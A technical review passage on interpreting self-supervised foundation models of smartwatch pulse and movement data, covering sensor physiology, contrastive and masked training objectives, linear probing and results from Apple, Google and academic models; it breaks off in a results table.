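# Interpreting self-supervised foundation models of wearable sensor data

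## Wearable sensor models and what it means to interpret them

Wearable foundation models are neural networks that turn the output of a smartwatch, ring or fitness band into a compact numerical summary. Simpler programs use this summary to estimate age, heart rate, sleep quality, illness and many other things. Engineers train the networks by self-supervised learning, using recordings without medical labels. They are called "foundation" models because one trained network can be reused for many tasks. Interpreting such a model means finding out what its summaries contain and what the predictions built on them depend on. The two most important signals here are movement and the pulse, which the device measures with light.

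### What the two sensors record

A photoplethysmography (PPG) sensor shines light from a small diode into the skin, and a detector records how much returns. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the vessels under the sensor, and blood absorbs light, so the returning light dims slightly. *An Overview of the Sensors for Heart Rate Monitoring* explains that most of the absorption comes from other tissue, venous blood and arterial blood that does not pulsate. The pulse is therefore a small variation on a large baseline, which drifts slowly with breathing.

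On a plot where up means more blood, a single pulse wave rises steeply to a systolic peak as the heart ejects blood. It then falls, dips at the dicrotic notch, and often rises again to a lower diastolic peak before the next beat. Near the heart, the notch marks the closing of the aortic valve. According to *Arterial pulse wave modeling and analysis for vascular-age studies*, the notch softens as the wave travels down the arm, and its timing may no longer match the valve's closing. The wave at the wrist is the sum of the wave coming from the heart and its reflections from elsewhere in the arterial tree.

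Age affects the signal through those echoes. Arteries stiffen with age, and stiffer arteries carry pressure waves faster. *Assessing hemodynamics from the photoplethysmogram to gain insights into vascular age* (Charlton, Paliakaite and colleagues, 2021) puts the wave speed in the aorta at about 6 metres per second in young adults and 10 in elderly ones. An echo that travels one metre in total would take about 167 milliseconds at the lower speed and 100 at the higher, so in an older person it arrives closer to the main peak and fills in the notch. In elderly people, the notch and the second peak have usually disappeared. The same change can occur in one person within a single session. In *Features from the photoplethysmogram and the electrocardiogram*, volunteers lost a clear notch during a drug infusion, which the researchers attribute to stiffening arteries and faster, larger echoes. The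 wave therefore reflects the state of the arteries, which usually, but not always, corresponds to a person's age.

Inferring the cause from the pulse wave is harder. Charlton and colleagues note that narrowed leg arteries and general arterial stiffness can have similar effects on the PPG, so it may be impossible to tell them apart. Other conditions have clearer effects. A disturbed heart rhythm affects the spacing of the pulses, whatever their shape, and sleep alters heart rate, breathing and movement together.

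An accelerometer records acceleration along three perpendicular axes. It also registers gravity, so even a motionless sensor records its own tilt, which reflects the posture of the arm. When the wearer keeps still, the sensor picks up the body's faint recoil as the heart pumps out blood (the ballistocardiogram), which the larger movements of walking would mask. Abbaspourazad, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Wearable Accelerometer Foundation Models for Health via Knowledge Distillation*, built Apple's accelerometer model from minutes when the wearer was still. They describe the signal as noisier than PPG and its relation to health as less well understood.

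Tremor reaches the sensor most directly, because the wrist itself shakes. In Parkinson's disease, the hand typically trembles 3 to 7 times a second as the forearm rotates. Essential tremor, a different disorder, occurs at 3 to 12 times a second and bends the joint back and forth. *A New Wrist-Worn Tool Supporting the Diagnosis of Parkinsonian Motor Syndromes* uses both the frequency and the direction of movement, because the frequencies overlap and only the pattern across the sensor's axes separates the two disorders.

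### From one minute of signal to a prediction

Apple's pulse model is a convenient example because *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (Abbaspourazad, Elachqar and colleagues, 2023) describes each step. Several times a day, while the wearer is fairly still, the watch records 60 seconds of green-light PPG on four optical channels. Software subtracts the ambient light, filters out the slowest and fastest fluctuations, resamples to 64 values a second where necessary, and rescales each channel to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each processed recording contains 4 × 3,840 = 15,360 numbers.

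These routine steps limit what any later analysis can find, because they remove absolute brightness and keep the shape and timing of the fluctuations. Apple's accelerometer recordings go through similar filtering, which presumably removes the constant pull of gravity and most direct information about posture.

The encoder, a convolutional network with 3.3 million parameters, maps the 15,360 numbers to a vector of 256 numbers, called the embedding. Nobody assigns a meaning to any of these entries. Training only pushes the encoder towards vectors that serve the training task, which here is roughly to produce similar vectors for separate minutes of data from the same person and dissimilar vectors for minutes from different people.

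The data set held about 19.9 million such minutes from 141,207 people, or some 140 each. To describe a person and not a minute, the researchers average. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are one wearer's recordings and $f$ is the encoder, the person's vector is

$$h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} f(x_t).$$

In a later Apple study, *Emergent Symbolic Structure in Health Foundation Models*, Katuwal, Koparkar and colleagues (2026) average in the same way and acknowledge that this gives a stable description of the person but discards everything that changes over time. If someone's heart fibrillates during 7 of 140 recorded minutes, normal rhythm makes up 95% of the average.

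The last step is a linear probe. The encoder stays frozen, and a simple model learns one weight for each of the 256 entries, plus a constant:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b.$$

The probe is kept simple so that it has little capacity to compute an attribute itself. It has 257 adjustable numbers, fitted on data from thousands of people. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that a very flexible probe may compute an attribute from stray cues or even noise, in which case its success reveals little about the embedding.

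A probe's success also means little if the same people appear in training and test data. Embeddings from one person tend to cluster together, so a probe trained on some minutes of a diabetic person's data could label the rest correctly by matching them to that person, even if the signal contained no trace of diabetes. Apple's studies prevent this with a participant-disjoint split, in which nobody appears in both sets. Katuwal and colleagues go further and analyze 30,000 people whose recordings were not used to train the encoder either.

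Researchers usually report the result as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Suppose three people with heart disease score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four people without it score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Matching each person with the disease to each person without it gives twelve pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all four healthy scores, the 0.6 is higher than three and the 0.4 is higher than two, so the AUC is 9/12 = 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it. Making the disease ten times rarer would not change it either, though most of the people above any alarm threshold might then be healthy.

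### Plentiful recordings, scarce labels

Researchers use self-supervised learning because medical labels are expensive. The labels come from long studies in which specialists annotate data from a limited number of participants, whereas a watch records in the background at almost no cost. PPG-DaLiA, a widely used public data set for estimating heart rate, holds 71 hours of recordings from 15 people, while Apple's holds 19.9 million minutes, or about 330,000 hours. Apple's health labels are mostly participants' yes-or-no answers about their own medical history, and Abbaspourazad and colleagues call these labels sub-optimal.

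Apple has published encoders for pulse, accelerometer data and the electrocardiogram (ECG, the heart's electrical signal), all trained on data from volunteers in its Heart and Movement Study. Google's main family of models, LSM, was trained on up to 40 million hours of data from 165,000 people, and a related model, SensorLM, links sensor data to language. Smaller and partly open pulse models include PaPaGei, *Pulse-PPG* (2025) and *AnyPPG* (2025), which comes from a Peking University group. A movement model was trained on 700,000 person-days of accelerometer data, and the mattress company Eight Sleep has built *BCG-FM* (2026) for bed-sensor recordings of the heart's recoil.

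These models take different inputs, so a finding about one may not apply to another. LSM receives minute-by-minute summaries, such as heart rate and step counts. *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers* (2026) uses a model of this type that takes 26 such features for each of the 1,440 minutes in a day and returns 384 numbers. That encoder doesn't receive the pulse wave, so a finding about wave shape in Apple's model has no direct counterpart there. Outsiders can check only some findings about these models. *Wearable Foundation Models Should Go Beyond Static Encoders* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the largest data sets are proprietary, and that notes on what the wearer was doing or feeling are often sparse or missing.

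### Why a doctor cannot simply look

A radiologist who doubts an algorithm's result can check the chest X-ray. Physicians can check pulse recordings in the same way for one kind of problem, irregular rhythm. In *Accuracy of Physicians Interpreting Photoplethysmography and Electrocardiography Tracings to Detect Atrial Fibrillation*, Gruwez, Evens and colleagues (2021) showed one-minute traces from 30 patients to 65 cardiologists, heart-rhythm specialists and cardiology trainees. Using the raw waves, these physicians identified 88.8% of the cases of atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke, and correctly ruled it out in 86.3% of the other traces. These figures rose to 95.5% and 92.5% when the physicians also saw two software-generated plots of the intervals between beats. All of the traces were of high quality. Even so, if 6% of a population had the disorder,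 fewer than a third of the people flagged from raw waves would have it.

Apart from rhythm, people can interpret little in these signals by eye. Medicine has no agreed description of how kidney disease or depression appears in a pulse wave. Charlton, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *The 2023 wearable photoplethysmography roadmap*, report that experts have not even agreed on the physiological origins of the PPG signal. Katuwal and colleagues count accelerometry among the "human-uninterpretable" signals. A prediction from an averaged embedding draws on a hundred or more separate minutes, so there is no single recording that a sceptical doctor could inspect to check it.

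Clinician review, the usual safeguard against a model's errors, is weaker when doctors have not learned to read the underlying signal. Review is fallible even for ECGs, which doctors do learn to read. In *Primary Care Physicians’ Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation*, 196 physicians recognised 74.2% of the fibrillation tracings, and a wrong automated reading multiplied the odds of a misclassification by about 32. A doctor given an embedding-based score for liver disease would have less basis for spotting an error. Checking therefore has to happen largely on the model itself, which is the practical reason to interpret it.

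### Readable, located, used

The question "Does the model know the wearer's age?" can mean three things, and each needs its own experiment. It can mean whether a probe can read age from the embedding, which component (a direction in the 256-dimensional space) carries age, or whether a given prediction, such as a heart-disease score, uses age.

It is tempting to slide from readable to used. A toy embedding with only two entries, $a$ and $b$, shows why the step fails. Let $a - b$ track age and $a + b$ track heart disease, and take two people with embeddings (2, 1) and (1, 2). An age probe returns 1 and −1, so it tells them apart. A disease probe that adds the entries returns 3 for both. Age is fully readable from the very numbers that go into the disease score, and it makes no difference to the score. (Neither entry carries age alone, incidentally. The direction that runs up $a$ and down $b$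 does, which is why finding the component is a task in its own right.)

If we fit the disease probe on a population in which older people are sicker, it may learn $1.5a + 0.5b$, which gives the two people scores of 3.5 and 2.5. The prediction now depends on age, but the embeddings have not changed. The age probe therefore returns exactly what it did before, and no age probe could reveal the difference.

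Medical imaging researchers have disagreed about what it means when a patient's attributes can be predicted from a model's internal features. Earlier work showed that a new final layer can predict a patient's self-reported race from the features of a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, which radiologists have not been able to do from the images. The researchers concluded that such networks risk relying on race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, objected that the new layer learns its own weights. Its success shows that race can be predicted from the features, but the diagnosis depends on the original layer's weights. The objection is correct, but it does not show that encoding these attributes is harmless. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found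 that age, race and sex could be predicted from models' features across several kinds of medical image, and linked this encoding to unequal performance between groups. Finding an encoded attribute is therefore a reason to investigate whether a model relies on it, but a poor basis for concluding that it does or does not.

Whether a diagnosis based on a wearable encoder uses age has to be checked separately for each predictor. An encoder trained without labels makes no diagnosis itself. The diagnosis comes from a probe or product that someone attaches later, and Apple's accelerometer encoder alone was used for 46 different health targets. One of those probes may rely heavily on age while another does not use it.

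The natural way to look is to take the attribute out and see what changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this for language models: find the direction $w$ from which a probe reads the attribute, subtract from each embedding its part along that direction,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and run the original task again. In the toy case, deleting the age direction leaves the score $a + b$ at 3 for both people, whereas the scores from $1.5a + 0.5b$ move from 3.5 and 2.5 to 3 and 3. Real embeddings are less tidy. Barez and colleagues caution that an unchanged result does not prove the attribute idle, since a second copy may sit elsewhere, and that a deletion can damage other information along with its target. Katuwal and colleagues, who split Apple's embeddings into components and matched them with health conditions, did not attempt this last step and list the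 connection between components and predictions among the open problems.

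## How the training task shapes what a model encodes

Engineers control which facts about a wearer go into an embedding only indirectly, by choosing a training task that needs no labels. The encoder learns to keep information that lowers its error on that task. Other information may survive because it is entangled with useful information, but training does nothing specifically to preserve it. Researchers can therefore use the task to predict some properties of an embedding before fitting a probe, and they have tested several of these predictions by changing the task while keeping most of the model the same.

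### Recognising the wearer

Contrastive learning trains an encoder by comparing the vectors it produces for different recordings. In the participant-level version, which Apple used for its pulse model, each training batch holds two separate minutes of data from each of many people. The loss falls when vectors from the same person point in more similar directions than vectors from different people.

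The usual loss is called InfoNCE. For one minute, let $s_+$ be the cosine similarity between its vector and that of its partner from the same person (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), and let $s_j$ be its similarity to the minute of stranger $j$. Then

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(s_+/\tau)}{\exp(s_+/\tau) + \sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. Suppose the partner has a similarity of 0.9 and two strangers have 0.3 and 0.1, with $\tau = 0.1$. Dividing by the temperature gives 9, 3 and 1, and the exponentials are about 8,103, 20 and 3. The fraction is 8,103/8,126 = 0.997 and the loss is 0.003. In effect the encoder has sat a multiple-choice test on whose minute this is, and has put 99.7% of its probability on the right answer.

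If the similarities instead follow the wearer's circumstances, the partner minute, which comes from a different time of day, gets 0.3, while a minute from a stranger in the same state gets 0.9. The fraction drops to 0.0025 and the loss rises to 6.0.

A more general calculation shows why this favours stable traits. Suppose an embedding has length one, with a share $a$ of its squared length encoding lasting traits, such as arterial stiffness, and the remaining $1-a$ encoding the momentary state, such as a racing heart. If two minutes of data from one person match on traits but not at all on state, their similarity is $a$. A minute from a stranger in the same state matches only on state, so its similarity is $1-a$. These similarities are 0.9 and 0.1 when $a = 0.9$, but both are 0.5 when $a = 0.5$, and the embeddings then don't distinguish the same person from the stranger, so training increases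 $a$.

Non-medical traits, such as the anatomy of the wrist or a habit of wearing the strap loose, work just as well if they last from one minute to the other. Together, such traits identify the wearer, which has consequences for privacy. A fever or a bad night's sleep makes two minutes from the same person less alike, as does the onset of a disease between the two recordings, so the loss penalises an encoder for registering these changes.

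Two things weaken this effect. First, some momentary quantities are partly personal. People differ in their usual resting heart rate, for example, so encoding heart rate helps somewhat in reducing the loss. Second, the loss is computed on the output of a small extra network, the projection head, rather than on the embedding itself. In Apple's model, the head reduces the embedding from 256 numbers to 128. The embedding can therefore retain information that the head filters out.

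### Apple's pulse and ECG models of 2023

Abbaspourazad and colleagues trained one encoder on pulse recordings and another on ECGs, using nearly the same method. ECGs were scarcer because the wearer has to start each one and hold a finger to the watch's crown for 30 seconds. There were 3.7 million ECGs from 106,643 people, less than a fifth of the number of pulse recordings. Each person's ECGs came from an average of 23 different days, compared with 93 for pulse recordings. Everyone contributed at least four recordings, and the researchers kept the number per person as even as they could. All participants were adults in the United States with access to an Apple Watch.

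Both encoders are convolutional networks of 16 blocks in the style of EfficientNet, a compact design from image recognition. Before each comparison, software distorts the two recordings at random. It may blank out a stretch, add noise, warp the amplitude, shuffle the optical channels, or stretch and squeeze time. The encoder has to match the pair despite these distortions, so the embedding can discard the kinds of variation they introduce. One recording of each pair also goes through a copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of the encoder's past weights, which makes the matching a little harder.

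A second term in the loss, KoLeo regularisation, keeps the vectors spread out:

$$L_{\text{KoLeo}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \min_{j \neq i} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 .$$

It looks only at each vector's nearest neighbour in the batch. A neighbour at a squared distance of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the sum and one at a squared distance of 1 adds nothing, so the term discourages crowding. Apple gave it a weight of 0.1 and set the InfoNCE temperature to 0.04. (The 2023 paper prints InfoNCE without the partner's own term in the denominator, which would turn the 0.003 of the worked example into −5.9. Apple's later accelerometer paper includes the term.)

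Most of these refinements mattered little. Linear probes on the pulse embeddings of people outside the training set estimated age with an average error of 3.19 years. Removing KoLeo raised the error to 3.22, as did using a variant of SimCLR, a standard contrastive method. The error was 3.82 with BYOL, which doesn't contrast one person's recordings with another's. The network design also made little difference to smooth effective rank, a rough count of how many independent dimensions the embeddings occupy. The rank was 104 for the default encoder, 105 for a transformer, and 96 for a residual network five times the size.

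When the researchers instead paired two distorted copies of the same minute, the usual practice elsewhere, the error on age more than doubled. In the later accelerometer study, Abbaspourazad and colleagues made the same change to a pulse encoder, and the error fell for quantities that vary from minute to minute. These were heart rate and two measures of its variability, SDNN (the standard deviation of the intervals between beats) and RMSSD (which measures how much each interval differs from the one before).

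| Linear probe on pulse embeddings | Pairs: two minutes from one person | Pairs: two copies of one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Age, average error (years) | 3.19 | 6.60 |
| Body mass index, average error (kg/m²) | 2.54 | 4.05 |
| Sex, AUC | 0.993 | 0.870 |
| Heart rate, average error (beats per minute) | 2.51 | 1.20 |
| SDNN, average error (ms) | 12.24 | 7.17 |
| RMSSD, average error (ms) | 11.76 | 8.02 |

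The last three figures in the right-hand column come from the paper's main results. The direct comparison gives 1.21, 6.58 and 8.40 instead, probably by a copying error, because these are exactly the results of a different model, the distilled accelerometer encoder. The conclusion holds with either set. It also doesn't depend on averaging, which only the probes for age, body mass index and sex use. From a single minute, without averaging, the error on age is 4.28 years with participant pairs and 8.43 years without them.

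Changing what the training task counts as "the same" halves the error on age and doubles the error on heart rate. But the loss does not fully predict what a model encodes. Heart rate can still be estimated to within 2.5 beats per minute from an encoder that has learned to recognise people, so participant-level training weakens momentary information without erasing it.

Apple's researchers also tested how well the pulse embeddings predicted participants' answers to health questions, compared with a baseline of age, sex, body mass index, ethnicity and heart rate. The embeddings did clearly better for diabetes (AUC 0.866 against 0.804), smoking (0.853 against 0.704) and antidepressant use (0.837 against 0.658). They were barely better for arthritis (0.785 against 0.782) and marginally worse for cancer (0.799 against 0.802). The answers covered past diagnoses, current medicines and habits, which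 are mostly lasting facts of the kind that participant pairs favour, and the evaluation did not test whether the embeddings could detect illness on the day of recording.

The ECG encoder did worse on almost every target, with an error of 6.33 years on age, but did better on heart failure (0.839 against 0.802). A pulse encoder trained on a similar number of recordings still reached 3.38 years, so the amount of data does not explain the gap. The researchers suggest that ECGs may hold less of this information, or that the method suits them less well. The training loss gives some support to the second explanation. ECGs from one person closely resemble each other, and the ECG encoder reached a much lower InfoNCE loss. The gradient of InfoNCE is proportional to the probability the encoder still assigns to wrong answers, so once a few obvious features identify the wearer, training does little to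 make the encoder learn subtler ones. Apple had anticipated the problem and doubled the probability of most distortions for ECGs, but the gap remained.

Later work still uses this recipe. *BCG-FM* reports that Apple extended it to 213,000 participants to build PpgAge, an estimate of age from the pulse, and applies InfoNCE and KoLeo to bed-sensor recordings. It pairs recordings of the same sleeper from different nights, up to 90 days apart. It does not distort them, because the distortions that helped with pulse data did not help with bed-sensor data. Training on pairs that far apart rewards the encoder for ignoring anything that changes over a season. Apple's *RelCon* (2024) applied contrastive training to 2.56-second windows of ordinary movement from 87,376 people. A window that short can contain a gesture or a few steps, but not a daily routine.

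### Filling in hidden data

Masked reconstruction involves no comparison between people. The trainer hides part of a recording, and the model has to fill it in from the rest. If $M$ is the set of hidden values, the loss is the average squared error

$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} (x_m - \hat{x}_m)^2 .$$

Narayanswamy, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Large Sensor Model (LSM) this way in *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models*. Each example is a grid of 26 signals over 300 minutes, including heart rate, steps, skin temperature and skin conductance. They hid 80% of each grid during training. To fill the gaps, the model has to learn how the signals move together and change over time. For instance, a burst of steps suggests that the missing heart rate was high.

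The squared error also determines what the model can fail to encode. The grid has 7,800 values, of which 6,240 are hidden. If the model misses a one-minute spike of two standard deviations in one signal, the loss rises by 4/6,240, or about 0.0006. By comparison, LSM's error is 0.11 when it fills in ten-minute sensor dropouts. Ignoring short, rare events therefore barely raises the loss, and a heart-rhythm disturbance may be such an event. The loss does not specifically reward encoding the wearer's identity either. A wearer's typical heart rate helps to fill a gap, but the model can usually infer it from the visible fifth of the grid.

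The results fit this description fairly well. Narayanswamy and colleagues trained three alternatives on the same data that learn by matching different views of an example. A linear probe on LSM's embeddings distinguished exercise from non-exercise with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 66.0% to 67.6% for the alternatives. When the probe had to classify eight activities, LSM had no advantage, with 49.4% accuracy against 50.3% for the best alternative. Masking seems to have made it easy to detect whether someone was exercising, but not which exercise they were doing. The study also found that, for a fixed number of hours, recordings from fewer people lowered the reconstruction error about as well as recordings from many. This makes sense because the training task doesn't require the model to identify whose data it is.

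Some information was lost before LSM's training began. The model receives one value per minute, which is too coarse to show the pulse wave. Narayanswamy and colleagues filled gaps in the recordings with straight lines between the neighbouring values, so part of the model's score presumably comes from reproducing those lines. The filling also hides where the gaps were, although they note that gaps often reflect real events such as charging or a loose strap. More data would not restore the lost information, and the gains from adding data shrink beyond about 10 million hours, with minimal further benefit from training on 40 million.

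Masking works differently on a raw waveform. In the accelerometer study, Abbaspourazad and colleagues cut a minute of pulse signal into 192 pieces of about 0.3 seconds and gave the encoder only 38 of them. At 60 beats per minute, each beat covers about three pieces, so the encoder has to represent the timing of each beat quite precisely to fill the gaps well. A probe on its embeddings predicted heart rate to within 0.34 beats per minute. The figure was 1.20 for an encoder trained by matching copies of the same minute and 1.13 for a transformer trained the same way, so the type of network does not explain the difference.

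With accelerometer data the ranking reversed. Masked training gave an error of 4.47 beats per minute and contrastive training 2.33, and on age the errors were 7.73 and 4.96 years, respectively. The researchers attribute this to the noisy signal from a still wrist, since a model that has to reproduce the signal must also reproduce the noise, while a contrastive encoder can ignore it. So whether masking is better for momentary information depends on whether the momentary part of the signal is predictable.

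### Pairing by the shape of the pulse

Another option is to keep the contrastive loss but change which recordings count as a pair. According to *AnyPPG*, which describes and tests several earlier pulse models, PaPaGei has two versions. PaPaGei-P pairs recordings by person, as Apple does, while PaPaGei-S bases its comparisons on indices computed from the pulse wave, so recordings with similar waves are matched even if they come from different people. Pulse-PPG takes a related approach using motifs, short patterns that recur in the signal. Such tasks reward an encoder for describing the wave in detail. They give it less reason to separate two people whose waves look alike, or to encode pulse rate, since a beat can have the same shape at 60 per minute as at 80.

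As expected, the version of PaPaGei that pairs by person was better at recognising people from their pulse than the version that pairs by shape, with an AUC of 0.99 against 0.88 in a test with 35 participants. Also as expected, it estimated heart rate more accurately in three of four data sets (with an error of 11.69 beats per minute against 12.88 in PPG-DaLiA, for example), but it was less accurate in the fourth.

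However, identity is hard to remove from what a model encodes. Pulse-PPG scored 1.00 on the same recognition test, and so did a plain SimCLR encoder trained only to match copies of the same recording. The shape of the wave varies from person to person, so an encoder that describes the wave well will tend to describe the person too, even if the training task doesn't require it. The test was also fairly easy because it included only 35 people.

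### Guidance from another signal

An encoder can also learn from a second sensor recording at the same time. *AnyPPG* uses 10-second pulse recordings with simultaneous ECGs, about 110,000 hours from 58,796 people. The loss is again InfoNCE, but each pair consists of a pulse recording and its matching ECG. This trains the pulse encoder to capture what the two signals share, above all the timing and regularity of the beats. Motion artefacts at the wrist don't show up in the ECG, so the encoder can drop them. It can also drop real information about the arteries if the ECG doesn't reflect it.

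The group trained SimCLR and BYOL on the same pulse data with the same network, which isolates the effect of the ECG. The gain was largest on BUT PPG, a set of recordings of variable quality from 50 people, where the heart rate error fell from 7.63 beats per minute with SimCLR to 5.47 with the ECG. Blood pressure estimates improved there too. On a much larger blood pressure data set, though, the ECG made practically no difference (15.62 against 15.70 mmHg for systolic pressure), and it made none on age (6.08 years against 6.09). The ECG seems to have helped mainly with timing in poor recordings.

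AnyPPG depends indirectly on labeled data. Its ECG encoder, which stays frozen during training, comes from an earlier project that trained it on more than 10 million ECGs with diagnoses attached. Some information from doctors' diagnoses may have reached the pulse model through this encoder.

Apple used the same idea to improve its accelerometer model. Abbaspourazad and colleagues first trained a pulse encoder by masking and froze it as the "teacher". They then trained an accelerometer encoder, the "student", on about 20 million minutes of simultaneous watch recordings of both signals from 172,318 people. They used InfoNCE to train the student to produce a vector close to the teacher's for the same minute and far from the teacher's for other minutes. This procedure is called knowledge distillation.

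The researchers tested the match on about 19,000 minutes of data from 1,000 people who were not in the training data. For each minute's accelerometer embedding, the most similar pulse embedding came from the same minute 99.2% of the time, compared with about 0.01% by chance. For an accelerometer encoder trained on its own, the rate was 0.18%, even after its embeddings were rotated and scaled to fit the pulse embeddings as closely as possible.

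The two embeddings must share something specific to the minute. Each person contributed about 19 minutes, so an encoder that captured only the wearer's identity would have matched the right minute about one time in 19. The shared information is most likely the exact timing of the heartbeats, which the pulse sensor registers as blood flow and the accelerometer as the body's recoil. The student's embeddings can match the teacher's almost perfectly without containing all the same information, because they only have to agree well enough to single out one minute among thousands. The student's error on heart rate was 1.19 beats per minute, while the teacher's was 0.34.

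Distillation cut the errors on heart rate, SDNN and RMSSD by 49%, 34% and 23% compared with the best accelerometer encoder trained without a teacher. The paper's summary also applies the 23% to 49% range to the comparison with networks trained directly on labels, but when all the labels were available, the reductions relative to those networks were smaller, roughly 26%, 16% and 12%. They were much larger when labels were scarce. The gains were smaller for lasting traits. The error on age fell from 4.96 to 4.04 years, the AUC for diabetes rose from 0.810 to 0.829, and the improvements for heart failure and stroke were not statistically significant.

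Freezing the teacher was essential. When the researchers trained both encoders together, the student's error on heart rate roughly doubled, to 2.36 beats per minute. They suspect that the pulse encoder, when it isn't frozen, learns simpler embeddings that the accelerometer encoder can match easily. If so, training two encoders on shared content carries a general risk that they will agree because both encode less information.

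The choice of distortions also mattered here, and the full random mixture worked best. When stretching and squeezing time was the only distortion, the error on SDNN was 10.47 ms, compared with 6.98 ms for no distortion. Training with only that distortion teaches the encoder to ignore changes in timing, which it needs to detect to estimate SDNN.

In *PPG-DISTILL*, Ni, Kataria and colleagues (2025) argue that distillation can lose local pulse shape and rhythm when it matches only one vector for the whole signal. They distilled PaPaGei into a small pulse model for detecting atrial fibrillation. Matching whole-signal features and predictions raised the small model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.64 to 0.67. When they also matched short stretches of the signal and the relations between them, it rose to 0.77. The small model also learned from labels, so the result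 does not transfer directly to Apple's encoder, but it suggests that a model can closely match whole-signal embeddings and still miss clinically important detail.

### Guidance from text, and a picture of clusters

Another recent method, *HiPPT*, describes the pulse in words. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at the electronics company OPPO, used over 4 million recordings from about 202,000 smartwatch users. Software writes two captions for each recording. One describes features of the wave, such as the length of the heart cycle and the interval between the two peaks. The other describes the wearer and the time of day, for example a 36-year-old woman of normal weight at 8:19 a.m.

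Training has three parts. The first matches each recording to the caption about its wave. The second pools recordings that share an age group, sex, weight category and time of day, and matches the pooled vector to a caption about that group. In the third, the model fills in words missing from a caption using the pulse signal. It got 71% of the missing words right with the real signal and 17% when the signal's features were set to zero, so the answers did not come from the surrounding text alone.

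The second part is almost the reverse of Apple's approach. It pools recordings from different people of the same demographic type, so it treats two middle-aged overweight men in the morning as the same. This rewards the encoder for capturing age, sex and build, but a disease that only one of the men has can get lost because no caption mentions it. "Zero-shot" is also a rather generous term for the model's ability to name a wearer's age group, sex and weight category without further training, since the captions contained exactly these facts. Removing age from the text raised the error on age only from 7.05 to 7.22 years, but the pooling still sorted people by age group, so the experiment did not really remove age from the training.

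Wang and colleagues compared their model, HiPPT, with a baseline that follows Apple's 2023 method. They plotted both sets of embeddings in two dimensions using t-SNE, which is designed to keep close neighbours together. The baseline's embeddings clustered by individual, whereas HiPPT's grouped people of the same age group, sex and weight category. As a second illustration, they used each model's embeddings to find the ten recordings most similar to one from an overweight young woman. Most of the recordings found with HiPPT came from people like her, which was not true of the baseline.

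This is weak evidence by itself. The comparison is visual, the retrieval example concerns one person, and the researchers were promoting a competing method. They report no measure of how strongly either set of embeddings clusters. Still, the clustering is easy to believe. Apple's own t-SNE map from 2023, with 20 recordings from each of ten people, also showed clusters by participant, and Apple's researchers said they had expected this.

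Wang and colleagues' further conclusion that the baseline "fails to distinguish" between physiological types is more doubtful. People can form tight, separate clusters on a map even when those clusters line up by age along some direction in the original space, and a linear probe would find that direction. The group's own probe results suggest that this happened with the baseline. The Apple-style embeddings predicted age with an average error of 7.53 years, against 7.05 for HiPPT, and sex with an AUC of 0.79, against 0.83. Both gaps are smaller than the variation between test rounds, which was about 0.8 years for age and 0.07 for the AUC.

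## What linear probes find in the embeddings

Researchers have fitted linear probes to embeddings of movement, pulse and whole weeks of behaviour. The probes can predict many traits, but how impressive that is depends heavily on what the embeddings are compared with.

### A day of wrist movement

Wang, McGagh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement*, trained a model called Sensori on movement alone. The 122,640 participants, drawn from four population studies, wore a research accelerometer on the wrist for about a week. UK Biobank had 94,089 participants, the China Kadoorie Biobank 20,626, the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing (ELSA) 3,320 and the American health survey NHANES 4,605. The team trained the model on about 80% of the participants in the two biobanks and kept the other 31,603 people, including everyone in ELSA and NHANES, for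 testing. They split UK Biobank by geography, training on participants from most of England and testing on those from Scotland, Wales and two centres in north-east England.

Sensori takes a full day of data at ten readings a second, or 864,000 readings per axis. Convolutional layers condense each minute into a vector, and averaging reduces these to 288 vectors, one for every five minutes. A transformer, a network that relates each part of a sequence to all the others, processes these vectors. The average of its outputs is the day's embedding, which has 768 numbers.

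Training combined masking with a participant-level contrastive loss. For the first 250 passes through the data, the software hid half of the five-minute vectors, and the model had to pick each hidden one out of 31 candidates. The candidates all came from the same person and day, so recognising the wearer did not help. For the last 50 passes, the team added the contrastive loss, which paired two days from the same person. They added it late to avoid overfitting, because each person had only a few days of data.

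The late contrastive stage seems to have added little information about age. In a pilot with 10,000 participants and a smaller network, a probe on embeddings from masking alone explained 49% of the variance in age. Adding delayed contrast, which rewards telling people apart, raised this to 51%, and doubling the size of the network raised it to 55%.

In the finished model, embeddings of one person on different days have a median cosine similarity of 0.941, against 0.614 for days from different people. The median for one person is almost the same (0.938) when comparing a weekday with a weekend day. Much of the similarity between different people probably reflects what all human days have in common. Suppose each embedding has length one and is the sum of three unrelated parts, one common to everybody, one specific to the person and one specific to the day. The similarity between different people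 is then the common part's share of the squared length, about 0.61. The similarity within a person also includes the personal share, about 0.33, which leaves 0.06 for the day. By this rough estimate, differences between people account for 85% of the variation between embeddings, and differences between days account for 15%.

The last stage of training rewarded this pattern, so the similarities mainly confirm that it holds for people outside the training set. Averaging several days still improved the probes for every target, and the second day usually brought the largest gain. The exception was sex, for which a single day already gave an AUC of 0.995.

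### What the movement probes could read

The strictest test of Sensori's embeddings was to fit a probe on the UK Biobank training group and apply it unchanged to the other groups.

| Target of the probe | UK Biobank | China Kadoorie | ELSA | NHANES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (AUC) | 0.996 | 0.969 | 0.988 | 0.976 |
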